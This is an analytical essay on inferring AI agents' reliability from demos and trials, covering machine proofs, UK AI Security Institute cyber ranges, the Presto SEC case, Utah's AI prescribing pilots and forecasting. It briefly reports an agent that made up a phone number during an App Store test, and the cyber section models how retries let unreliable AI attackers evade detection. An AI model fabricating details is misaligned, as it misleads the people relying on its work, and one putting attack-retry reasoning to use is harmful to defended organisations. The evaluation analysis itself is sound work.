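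Once an expert has confirmed the statement, the history of the proof no longer matters. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that "only its existence matters". If OpenAI's model had first produced 10,000 faulty proofs, the checkers would have rejected them, and the valid one would still be valid. Failed attempts matter much more when the check is unreliable. A company that runs twenty trials of a useless drug can expect one to look successful at the usual 5% level, so doctors need to know about the other nineteen.

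### What the proof leaves unknown

A valid proof doesn't show how much it cost to find. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The model isn't for sale, but at an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that output would cost $700. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the total cost could be far higher.

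The computing needed also varies widely between problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result in the October 6 papers took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to The Next Web, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

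People still have to understand the result, although the machine check made this less urgent. 许 reports that Impagliazzo, who helped review the refutation of his own hypothesis, called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. The reviewers prepared a clearer version before publication, and they plan a proof that people can read in full, with meetings to review it through 2027.

The success rate on the next problem is also unknown. Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis in the same month, apparently independently, so the success probably wasn't a fluke. But a company whose model had failed would have had nothing to announce, so we can't tell from these two successes how often models fail at such problems.

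According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the October 6 papers solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those OpenAI had given its model. The model must therefore have attempted more than 3,700. A mathematician with one particular problem should expect a similar model to fail on it, unless the problem is easier than OpenAI's average. A forecaster predicting whether AI will solve important open problems in the coming year should give much more weight to the 372 successes than to the failure rate. If failures took as long as successes, the total time including failed attempts was a little over 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per solved problem. That is very little for a major open problem.

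### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A failed cyberattack, unlike a failed proof attempt, can have consequences for the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studies the danger of AI cyberattacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. The institute usually gives a model several attempts, so its results show whether the model succeeds occasionally or consistently.

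One of the institute's smaller ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to gentic.news. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, but in 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

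The later report also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

On December 1, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both of these OpenAI models compromised the Zero Energy network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Both models had to do original security research to compromise the network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in.

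Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

### From first success to consistent success

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
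| by early May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| later | The Last Ones | newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| later | Cooling Tower | newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

Models that always beat the hardest network would probably also beat The Last Ones nearly every time. If so, consistent success followed the first success within eight months. Ord's constant-failure model, combined with METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, implies a slower change, with success on a single task taking about 13 months to rise from 30% to 90%.

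This comparison is loose, though, because the first success and the consistent ones came from different companies' models on different networks, and the setup error may have made Zero Energy considerably easier. Success in "every completed run" also doesn't mean that the models can't fail. A model with a substantial failure rate can still succeed a few times in a row, and the count excludes any runs that stopped early.

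The small numbers also make the middle of the timeline uncertain. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, but two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is harder to attribute to luck. On Zero Energy, the institute's results go straight from no successes to consistent success. A forecaster who expects years to pass between a first success and reliable performance could therefore have very little warning.

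Performance on one network is still a poor guide to cyberattacks in general. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), a large improvement on the 34 (15%) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. But it still failed most of Irregular's challenges, even though it succeeded in every completed run on the institute's hardest network.

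### What a failed attempt costs an attacker

An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. If a model succeeded in one run in ten on a network like Zero Energy, at $168 a run, breaking in would cost $1,680 on average. A model that always succeeded would save the attacker about $1,500, which hardly matters if the stolen data are worth millions.

This changes if the defenders notice failed attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, and the defenders detect each failure with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker gets in before that happens is

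s / (s + (1 − s) d)

The formula has the same form as the one for an imperfect check, because it again depends on which of two events comes first.

| Success rate of one attempt | No failures detected | 10% detected | 50% detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

(The table assumes that the attacker never gives up and that every attempt has the same chance of success.)

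If the defenders detect no failures, even an unreliable agent eventually gets in, and pass@k with a large k measures the danger. If they detect every failure, the attacker gets one attempt and the danger is pass@1. Since nobody was defending the institute's networks, we can learn little from its results about where real companies fall between these extremes. Good monitoring makes the most difference against unreliable agents. Detecting half of all failures cuts the chance that an agent with a 5% success rate gets in from near certainty to about 10%, but an agent with a 60% success rate still has a 75% chance.

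Detection protects a particular company better than it protects companies in general. A criminal who wants money can move on to another target. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and every failure is detected, a criminal who tries 100 companies once each will still break into five on average. A spy who wants one laboratory's secrets can't switch targets, and a failed attempt may reveal who is behind it or lead to retaliation. That spy needs a reliable agent, and so does anyone whose failures could damage the system they want to use.

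OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber risk doesn't require a particular success rate. A model reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. The UK institute thinks its December results support that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Leaving out a success rate makes sense for a warning threshold because an attacker can make up for a low rate with more attempts. It makes less sense when a company is deciding whether to let the same model test its systems unsupervised, since a test that goes wrong could shut down its business.

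### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence of inability

Ten failures in a row are reason enough for a buyer to reject an agent, but they are much weaker grounds for dismissing it as a threat. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, just as ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate that high. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, and the evaluator might report that it lacked the ability. An attacker who made 100 attempts with the same agent would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 each, those attempts would cost $16,800.

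More attempts won't show what an agent can do if the test holds it back. A model may fail because the evaluator gave it too little time or a poor scaffold, or because its safeguards made it refuse. A determined attacker may be able to remove those obstacles. If the model itself isn't capable enough, a later version may be. Every model had failed on Cooling Tower until a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the earlier failures didn't show that industrial systems would stay safe from AI.

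Evaluators can learn more from failed attempts by recording how far each one got. A model that completes 30 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and a model that completes three both fail, but the first may need only a small improvement or a few more tries to succeed.

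## What regulators have done: Presto's drive-throughs and Utah's prescribing pilot

Buyers and forecasters who want to know how often an agent fails usually have to rely on what the company tells them. Regulators can demand the information, investigate a company whose figures mislead, or let an agent work only while someone checks its decisions. American regulators investigated the restaurant technology company Presto Automation, and Utah is requiring checks on an AI that prescribes acne treatments.

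### What Presto told investors

Presto Voice was a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, found that Presto had made misleading statements about the system from November 2021 to May 2023 (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025).

Until September 2022, every Presto unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto's filings called it "our technology".

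Presto then began installing its own technology, which couldn't take orders by itself. It turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the orders. Yet in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer securities, Presto claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

| Technology in Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that needed a person off site |
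|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's | 2021 | some, share unknown |
| Presto's original version | September 2022 | all |
| Presto's advanced version | June 2023 (pilot) | about 70% |

Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted an order as free of intervention if nobody in the restaurant stepped in, even if a worker abroad had typed the whole order. An investor who didn't know this would have concluded that people helped with at most one order in twenty. By Presto's definition, the average for restaurants using its own technology was 85% in December 2023, so restaurant staff still had to help with about one order in seven.

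In October 2022 a Presto executive advised colleagues against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later another executive objected internally that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

More trials would not have revealed that people entered every order. A skeptical investor could have ordered a hundred meals, found nearly all of them correct, and calculated a high pass^k.

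### What the SEC's order requires

Presto raised about $59 million through two private sales of securities while it was making these statements. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. It imposed no fine (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*) and said it had considered Presto's finances, cooperation and corrected disclosures. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's stock the previous August, and a week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had acquired its assets and would run the business as a new private company.

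The SEC's investigation did more to correct Presto's misleading statements than its order did. Presto published its real intervention rates between October and December 2023, after it learned of the investigation. By then the misleading statements had stood for up to two years, and the order came more than a year later.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, which don't bind anyone else. Other companies therefore don't have to publish an intervention rate, define intervention in a particular way, or run trials before they announce an agent. But the law the SEC applied forbids anyone selling securities from obtaining money, even negligently, through an untrue statement of an important fact or an omission that makes other statements misleading. The law firm DLA Piper, in *SEC settlement highlights continued enforcement focus on AI washing* (2025), regards the order as a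 warning to public companies, but the law covers "any person" who offers securities, including private startups.

A company that quotes an automation rate without disclosing its human workers is taking a legal risk. Showing investors a video with no figures probably carries less legal risk, although the video may mislead them just as much. Claims aimed at customers usually fall under other rules, as Apple's Siri advertisements did.

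### How Utah's pilot works

Utah limits what an agent may do until its maker has shown some results. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

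Under one of these agreements, an AI from the New York company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments. Nolla says this is the first AI that a US state regulator has authorized to issue initial prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, then get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription after 10 to 15 minutes. They can also message a licensed physician through the app at any time, at no extra cost.

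Physicians check less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on.

| Patients | What physicians check | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | one physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | none given |

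Nolla can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the launch. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, and from suggesting in its advertising that Utah endorses the product.

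Utah had tried a similar design in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Mello (2026) notes in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and could help patients who struggle with costs or a shortage of doctors. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

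In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in May that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Utah still expanded the program in October. Besides Nolla's pilot, it added one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

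### What 100 or 500 cases can show

If the AI made no errors in 100 cases, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 cases without an error would put it below about 0.6%. This is far better evidence than any launch video, because Nolla doesn't choose which patients sign up and physicians check every case.

But Nolla doesn't need a perfect record to advance. If the agreement target means that physicians must agree with at least 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI could pass with five disagreements, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 10%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass 18% of the time, and one at exactly 95% would fail 38% of the time. The state can still refuse approval to an AI that passes by luck.

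Physicians can agree with the AI even when it is wrong. They review a prescription the AI has already written, and may approve a choice they wouldn't have made themselves. The questionnaire and photographs may also omit something that both the physicians and the AI need to know.

Rare severe errors are the hardest to catch. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of no such cases among the first 500 patients. Among 20,000 patients, there would be about ten. The first two stages may last only 12 weeks, so they could also miss harm that takes longer to appear.

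Only a tenth of ordinary prescriptions are reviewed in the final stage, so the review would probably miss a single dangerous one that nobody noticed. A side effect triggers a review even if the case is outside the sample. That helps when patients report harm, but not when a patient has something other than acne and doesn't get better.

A low overall error rate is also weak evidence that the AI handles unusual patients correctly. Suppose 2% of users have a condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment. There is a 13% chance that the first 100 patients include none of them. The first 500 would include about ten, and ten correct decisions would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for such patients.

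This is a reason to start with a narrow job. Doctronic has had more patients reviewed than Nolla, 1,250 to 500, but they are spread across 192 drugs, an average of between six and seven patients per drug. Nolla is also starting with acne, which it calls "well understood, low risk". Even if Nolla's AI made somewhat more mistakes than Doctronic's, they would probably do less harm.

All these calculations assume the AI stays the same. If Nolla replaced its model after 400 patients, most of the clean record would come from the old one. Under the agreement, Nolla can change its approved proposal only in writing and with everyone's signature. Whether a model update counts as such a change depends on how closely the proposal specifies the model. The safest rule would be to restart the count after any substantial update, although that would discourage Nolla from installing improvements.

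### Princeton's proposals

The Princeton researchers who measured agents' consistency and robustness have asked for similar checks on agents in general. In March 2026, they sent their proposals to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

The researchers recommend running every task several times with different wording, data formats and tools, and recording how often an agent breaks a rule and how much damage that does. An organization would set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from testing to real work, and would repeat the tests regularly because a new version may be less reliable than the last. The researchers also want organizations to report incidents, as airline staff do through the Aviation Safety Reporting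 System, so that others can learn from them.

The minimum scores would depend on the job. A chatbot that handles customers' money would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Rabanser and colleagues add that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who reviews its work can catch mistakes. By this reasoning, Nolla's AI should face its strictest test just before the final stage, when people will no longer review most of its prescriptions.

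The researchers specify a reliability level only for autonomous work in critical infrastructure and similar settings, which they think will probably require 99.9% to 99.999%. They write in their submission that no agent comes close, and they consider it implausible that agents will reach that level within a few years without research aimed at reliability. That forecast is debatable, because in Ord's model an agent that now succeeds at 90% of tasks of a given length would reach 99.9% in about two years at the current pace. But nobody has tested the model at such high success rates.

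In their own study, the researchers ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal that an agent is inconsistent but not to certify that it is reliable. An agent that succeeds five times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000.

### The case against fixed thresholds

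Those numbers are one reason to be wary of fixed thresholds. Software can score runs in a simulated shop cheaply, but a medical test needs experts. If Utah had required proof of a 99.9% success rate, two physicians would each have had to review 3,000 prescriptions and find no errors before the AI could work alone. A large company could afford this more easily than a startup, and either company might have to repeat it after every update.

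Aviation, which the Princeton group holds up as an example to follow, can't rely on trials alone either. US regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log that many. Engineers therefore have to work out how parts can fail and how likely each failure is. Nobody can yet list all the ways an AI model might misread a request. If a regulator applied aviation's numbers to AI without a comparable analysis, no company could produce the evidence required.

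Companies can also game a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security. Gaming a threshold can be easy. Presto reached 95% by not counting the people who did the work. A company could also choose easier test tasks, or have its agent hand every difficult case to a person. Handing over hard cases is good practice, but the success rate on the remaining cases is then a weaker measure of how much work the agent can do.

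The choice of score also matters. If a regulator required an outcome consistency of at least 0.8, an agent that always fails would qualify, while one that succeeds 90% of the time at every task would score 0.64 and be rejected. Requiring a minimum pass^k would avoid this problem. The Princeton group could correct its formula for outcome consistency quickly, but a legislature would have needed much longer if it had written the old formula into law.

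Delay also harms people. If someone can't afford a dermatologist and would otherwise go untreated, an AI with a 2% error rate may be a clear improvement, at least for a condition like acne. A fixed threshold ignores this unless the regulator sets it by comparison with the care that people now get. Utah's target of agreement with physicians partly does this, but it compares the AI with doctors whom some of these patients wouldn't have seen.

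Liability is an alternative that doesn't require a number. The Princeton submission cites Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible in 2024 for what its chatbot told a customer. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how often they happen. But liability works only after someone suffers harm, and only if the company can pay. Utah's combination of staged review and liability seems better than either alone. Publishing the results of repeated trials, including the failures, without setting a minimum avoids all of these objections.

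### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty on measured performance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other software. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

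The Act doesn't define an appropriate level. Article 15 doesn't mention repeated trials or pass^k, so a provider could test each task once and report the average. Technical standards may fill some of this gap. Even so, a company that had to report its accuracy and its method of measurement could not easily publish only a video.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing who can get credit. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. Most of the agents that companies have demonstrated publicly, including phone assistants, coding agents and drive-through order-takers, don't fall into either group when used for their ordinary purpose.

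## How to discount a demonstration in a forecast

The law rarely requires measured performance data for agents, so forecasters often have little more than a launch video. The procedure below turns such a video into a forecast, using an invented example. A startup releases a four-minute video in which its agent does one month's accounts for a bakery. The agent matches payments to invoices, emails a supplier about a missing receipt and prepares the sales-tax return, work that would take a bookkeeper about three hours. The startup doesn't say how many attempts it made. The forecaster wants to know when small businesses will be able to hand this job to an agent.

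### Name the quantity

"Hand the job to an agent" can mean several things, so the evidence needed depends on the meaning. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a month's accounts. Estimating how much bookkeeping agents could take over requires their average success rate across many businesses.

An owner who never checks the accounts needs an agent that can run for a long time without failing. If months are independent, an agent that succeeds in 90% of them has only a 28% chance of completing a year without an error. It would need a monthly success rate of 94.4% to have a 50% chance, and 99.1% to have a 90% chance.

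The video is much better evidence for the first question than for the other two.

### Revise the success rate

Let p be the agent's true success rate at the bakery's accounts. A forecaster with no other information might start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely and has a mean of 0.50. Bayes' rule then weights each value by its likelihood, the probability of this evidence if p had that value.

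If the startup made only one attempt, the likelihood of a success is p. With integrals running from 0 to 1, the new mean is

∫ p · p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 0.67

If the startup made n attempts and picked a success to publish, it had one to show with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The mean is then

∫ p [1 − (1 − p)^n] dp / ∫ [1 − (1 − p)^n] dp = (n + 3) / (2(n + 2))

For ten attempts, the forecaster's estimate of the agent's success rate is 13/24, or 0.54. For 100 attempts it is 0.505, barely above the starting estimate of 0.5, because nearly any agent that can do the job at all would succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

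In this calculation, the forecaster knows that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded, but not how many. If the startup disclosed that exactly one succeeded, the mean would fall to 0.17.

Usually the number of attempts, n, is unknown. The forecaster can then list plausible values, give each a probability and average the likelihoods using those probabilities as weights. If 1, 10 and 100 attempts seem equally likely beforehand, the mean estimate of the agent's success rate is 0.55. The video also makes higher values of n more likely, because a startup that tries more often is more likely to have a success to show. The probability that it made just one attempt drops from 33% to 21%. That probability should probably drop further if the startup doesn't say it succeeded on its first attempt, since it would have a good reason to say so.

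The starting estimate matters more than the guess about n. Suppose similar agents succeed at about 20% of such jobs, and the forecaster uses a prior with that mean (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4). One unselected success raises the estimate to 33%, a success selected from ten attempts raises it to 25%, and a success with the same uncertainty about n raises it to 24%. For any n, the estimate lies between the starting estimate and the estimate after a single unselected success.

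A video can change a forecast much more when the forecaster doubted that the agent could do the job at all. Suppose the forecaster gave a 40% chance that the agent could never do the accounts, and otherwise had a uniform prior over its success rate. The expected success rate was 30% before the video, and a genuine video raises it to 55%. If a startup with no working agent would release a convincing mock-up one time in ten, there is still about an 8% chance that the agent can't do the job.

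### Separate the choice of task from the choice of attempt

Perhaps the startup tried the accounts of ten businesses once each and filmed the one that worked. If the agent always succeeded with a fifth of businesses and always failed with the rest, the startup would find at least one success 89% of the time. The agent could then repeat the bakery's accounts perfectly in front of any audience, but it would still have only a one-in-five chance of succeeding with a new customer.

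Repeating the test on the bakery's accounts would not reveal this. As Milletarì and Kundu write, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix", so someone other than the startup has to choose the businesses.

Until that happens, the forecaster can use the revised 55% for the bakery and go back to 50% for other businesses. Leaving out the video lowers the estimate for those businesses by only five points. The 50% is close to the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone in October 2026, although those were research tasks rather than bookkeeping.

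### Adjust for the real job

OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours, and their odds of success were 37% lower than on tasks half as long. If a typical customer's accounts take six hours, twice as long as the bakery's, the same drop in odds would lower the bookkeeping agent's chance of success from 50% to 39%.

The bakery's records were also tidy. If only a quarter of customers keep such tidy records, and the agent succeeds half as often with the others, its average success rate falls to 24%. The halving is a guess, and it may partly double-count the effect of messy records, because OpenAI's figures come from real work that was sometimes messy too. Measuring the agent's success rate on ordinary customers' accounts would be better than making all of these adjustments.

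Human help needs a separate correction. The 24% is for an agent working alone. In OpenAI's September report, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the startup later quotes a success rate that includes such help, the unaided rate could be less than half as high.

The cost of errors determines what success rate is good enough. Say a bookkeeper charges $300 a month, the agent costs $10, and an unnoticed mistake costs $2,000 in penalties and repairs. An agent that nobody checks is cheaper than the bookkeeper only if it fails less than 14.5% of the time. An agent with a 24% success rate fails 76% of the time, far above that limit.

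The calculation changes if someone can check the work. Suppose a bookkeeper can find any mistake in an hour, for $50, and redo failed accounts for $300. The average cost is then $10 + $50 + 0.76 × $300 = $288, slightly less than hiring the bookkeeper for everything. So the agent may already be worth buying, even though it is far from working unsupervised. An automatic comparison with the bank statement would cost less but catch only some mistakes. It would reveal a missing payment, for instance, but not one in the wrong tax category. A buyer can rely on retries instead of a high success rate only where checks are cheap and nearly perfect, as with mathematical proofs.

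### Disclosures that shrink the discount

The startup could replace much of this guesswork with a few numbers. The table starts from the uniform prior each time.

| What the startup discloses | Estimated success rate | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| One success, number of attempts unknown | 55% | the bakery |
| One success on the only attempt | 67% | the bakery |
| Nine successes in ten attempts | 83% | the bakery |
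| One success in ten attempts | 17% | the bakery |
| Nine successes with 20 businesses that outsiders picked | 45% | businesses like those 20 |

The last row has a lower estimate than some of the others but is the most useful for predicting sales, because it describes potential customers. The startup should also list any businesses it tried and left out.

The startup should also report how many times a person intervened, and why. Entering a password that only the owner knows is different from correcting the tax return. The project's total cost is useful because it limits how many attempts the startup could have made. If one attempt costs $50 and the whole project cost $500, the startup made at most ten attempts.

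*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports details of a test that a video of the finished product would have left out. In the test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where to find certain login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished reviewing it. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review process.

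The researchers recommend that anyone running such a test define what it measures, document interventions, report the cost, analyze and release the logs, monitor the agent live and do dry runs first. A forecaster should count those dry runs as attempts if the evaluators used them to change the instructions. The researchers also recommend publishing the best result with a success rate per dollar, or a pass@k for a large k, where possible.

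### How fast reliability follows

The next step is to estimate how long the agent will take to get from 24% to a rate that customers can rely on. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called this process a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the last. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

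Normal Tech, where the Princeton researchers discuss their study of agent reliability, takes a similar view. It expects going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. It also notes that a straight line through the study's reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but does not accept that projection.

The same data can give very different dates depending on how a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 70% to 80% in a year. If it keeps gaining ten points a year, it will reach 100% in two more years. But its failure rate also fell by a third, from 30% to 20%. If the failure rate keeps falling by a third each year, the agent will take more than seven more years to reach 99% and will never reach 100%.

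The second method is usually better, because a success rate can't keep rising in a straight line past 100%. The three-year projection has two other problems. It extended an overall score that includes factors such as how steadily an agent uses computing power, so a perfect score wouldn't mean the agent always succeeds. It also came from the first version of the study, which had the mistake in its consistency formula.

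But although each nine takes the same effort, later ones may take less time if AI companies' budgets keep growing and their tools keep improving. At the current growth rate of METR's time horizons, Ord's simple model implies about one nine a year, roughly twice the pace Karpathy experienced at Tesla. The table applies that model to the bookkeeping agent, starting from 24%.

| Standard | Monthly success rate needed | Horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 19 months |
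|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper than a bookkeeper with no checking | 85.5% | 11 months | 22 months | 5 years |
| Even chance of a clean year | 94.4% | 17 months | 32 months | 7 years |
| 90% chance of a clean year | 99.1% | 26 months | 4 years | 12 years |

The 3.6-month figure is METR's recent one, 7 months was the trend when Ord proposed the model, and 19 months is the rough estimate for the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work. All these dates may be too early, because the model assumes a single failure rate and the customers with the worst records will probably take longest. A reasonable forecast for unsupervised bookkeeping is one to five years, with a small chance of much longer. This forecast depends far more on the speed of progress than on anything in the video.

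Much of the disagreement about how fast reliability will improve is about what causes the remaining failures. Karpathy expects a product to run into many separate "pockets of behavior that need patching". If that is right, each additional nine of reliability takes a new round of repairs. A better general model might instead remove many kinds of failure at once. The Princeton researchers call this the "gazillion-dollar question" and don't claim to know the answer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety have improved more than consistency because developers deliberately worked on those two. If so, consistency may improve faster once developers work on it.

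### Self-driving cars as a reference class

A forecaster can also look at how long a similar technology took, and self-driving cars have one of the longest records of impressive demonstrations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drives itself on roads |
| 2010 | Google's team finishes ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention |
| about 2014 | Karpathy gets a "perfect drive" around Palo Alto from the same project |
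| October 2016 | Tesla releases a video of a car driving itself |
| February 2023 | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports its first million miles with nobody at the wheel |
| June 2026 | Waymo reaches 271 million such miles |
| spring 2027 | Tesla's current target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars |

Tesla's video opened by claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* describes how the company made it, based on a 2022 deposition by Ashok Elluswamy, its director of Autopilot software. Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and a car crashed into a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build", not what customers could get in 2016. According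 to Fortune (2023), Tesla never mentioned these failures, either in the video or in public comments.

Tesla had therefore selected both the task and the attempt. Someone who took the video's date as the arrival date for self-driving customer cars would have been wrong by at least ten and a half years. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that even under the new target, owners' cars will drive unsupervised only where Tesla runs its robotaxis.

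Google's ten routes were much more demanding, but they couldn't show that the car was safe. Waymo currently estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A driver with a hundred times that rate would still complete 1,000 miles without an injury crash 69% of the time. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), which released old footage of the drives, concedes that demonstration videos are fun to make but the real challenge is scaling to millions of safe rides.

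Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. The first million miles could not have shown that the cars were safer, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had an 81% chance of completing them without a serious crash. Showing that a car is safer takes about 14 million miles without such a crash.

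Waymo's crash record has limits. The company analyzed the data itself, although it must report crashes to federal regulators, and it says no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Crash rates also don't measure how much people help the cars. Karpathy suspected in 2025 that remote staff were more involved than riders realize, but admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

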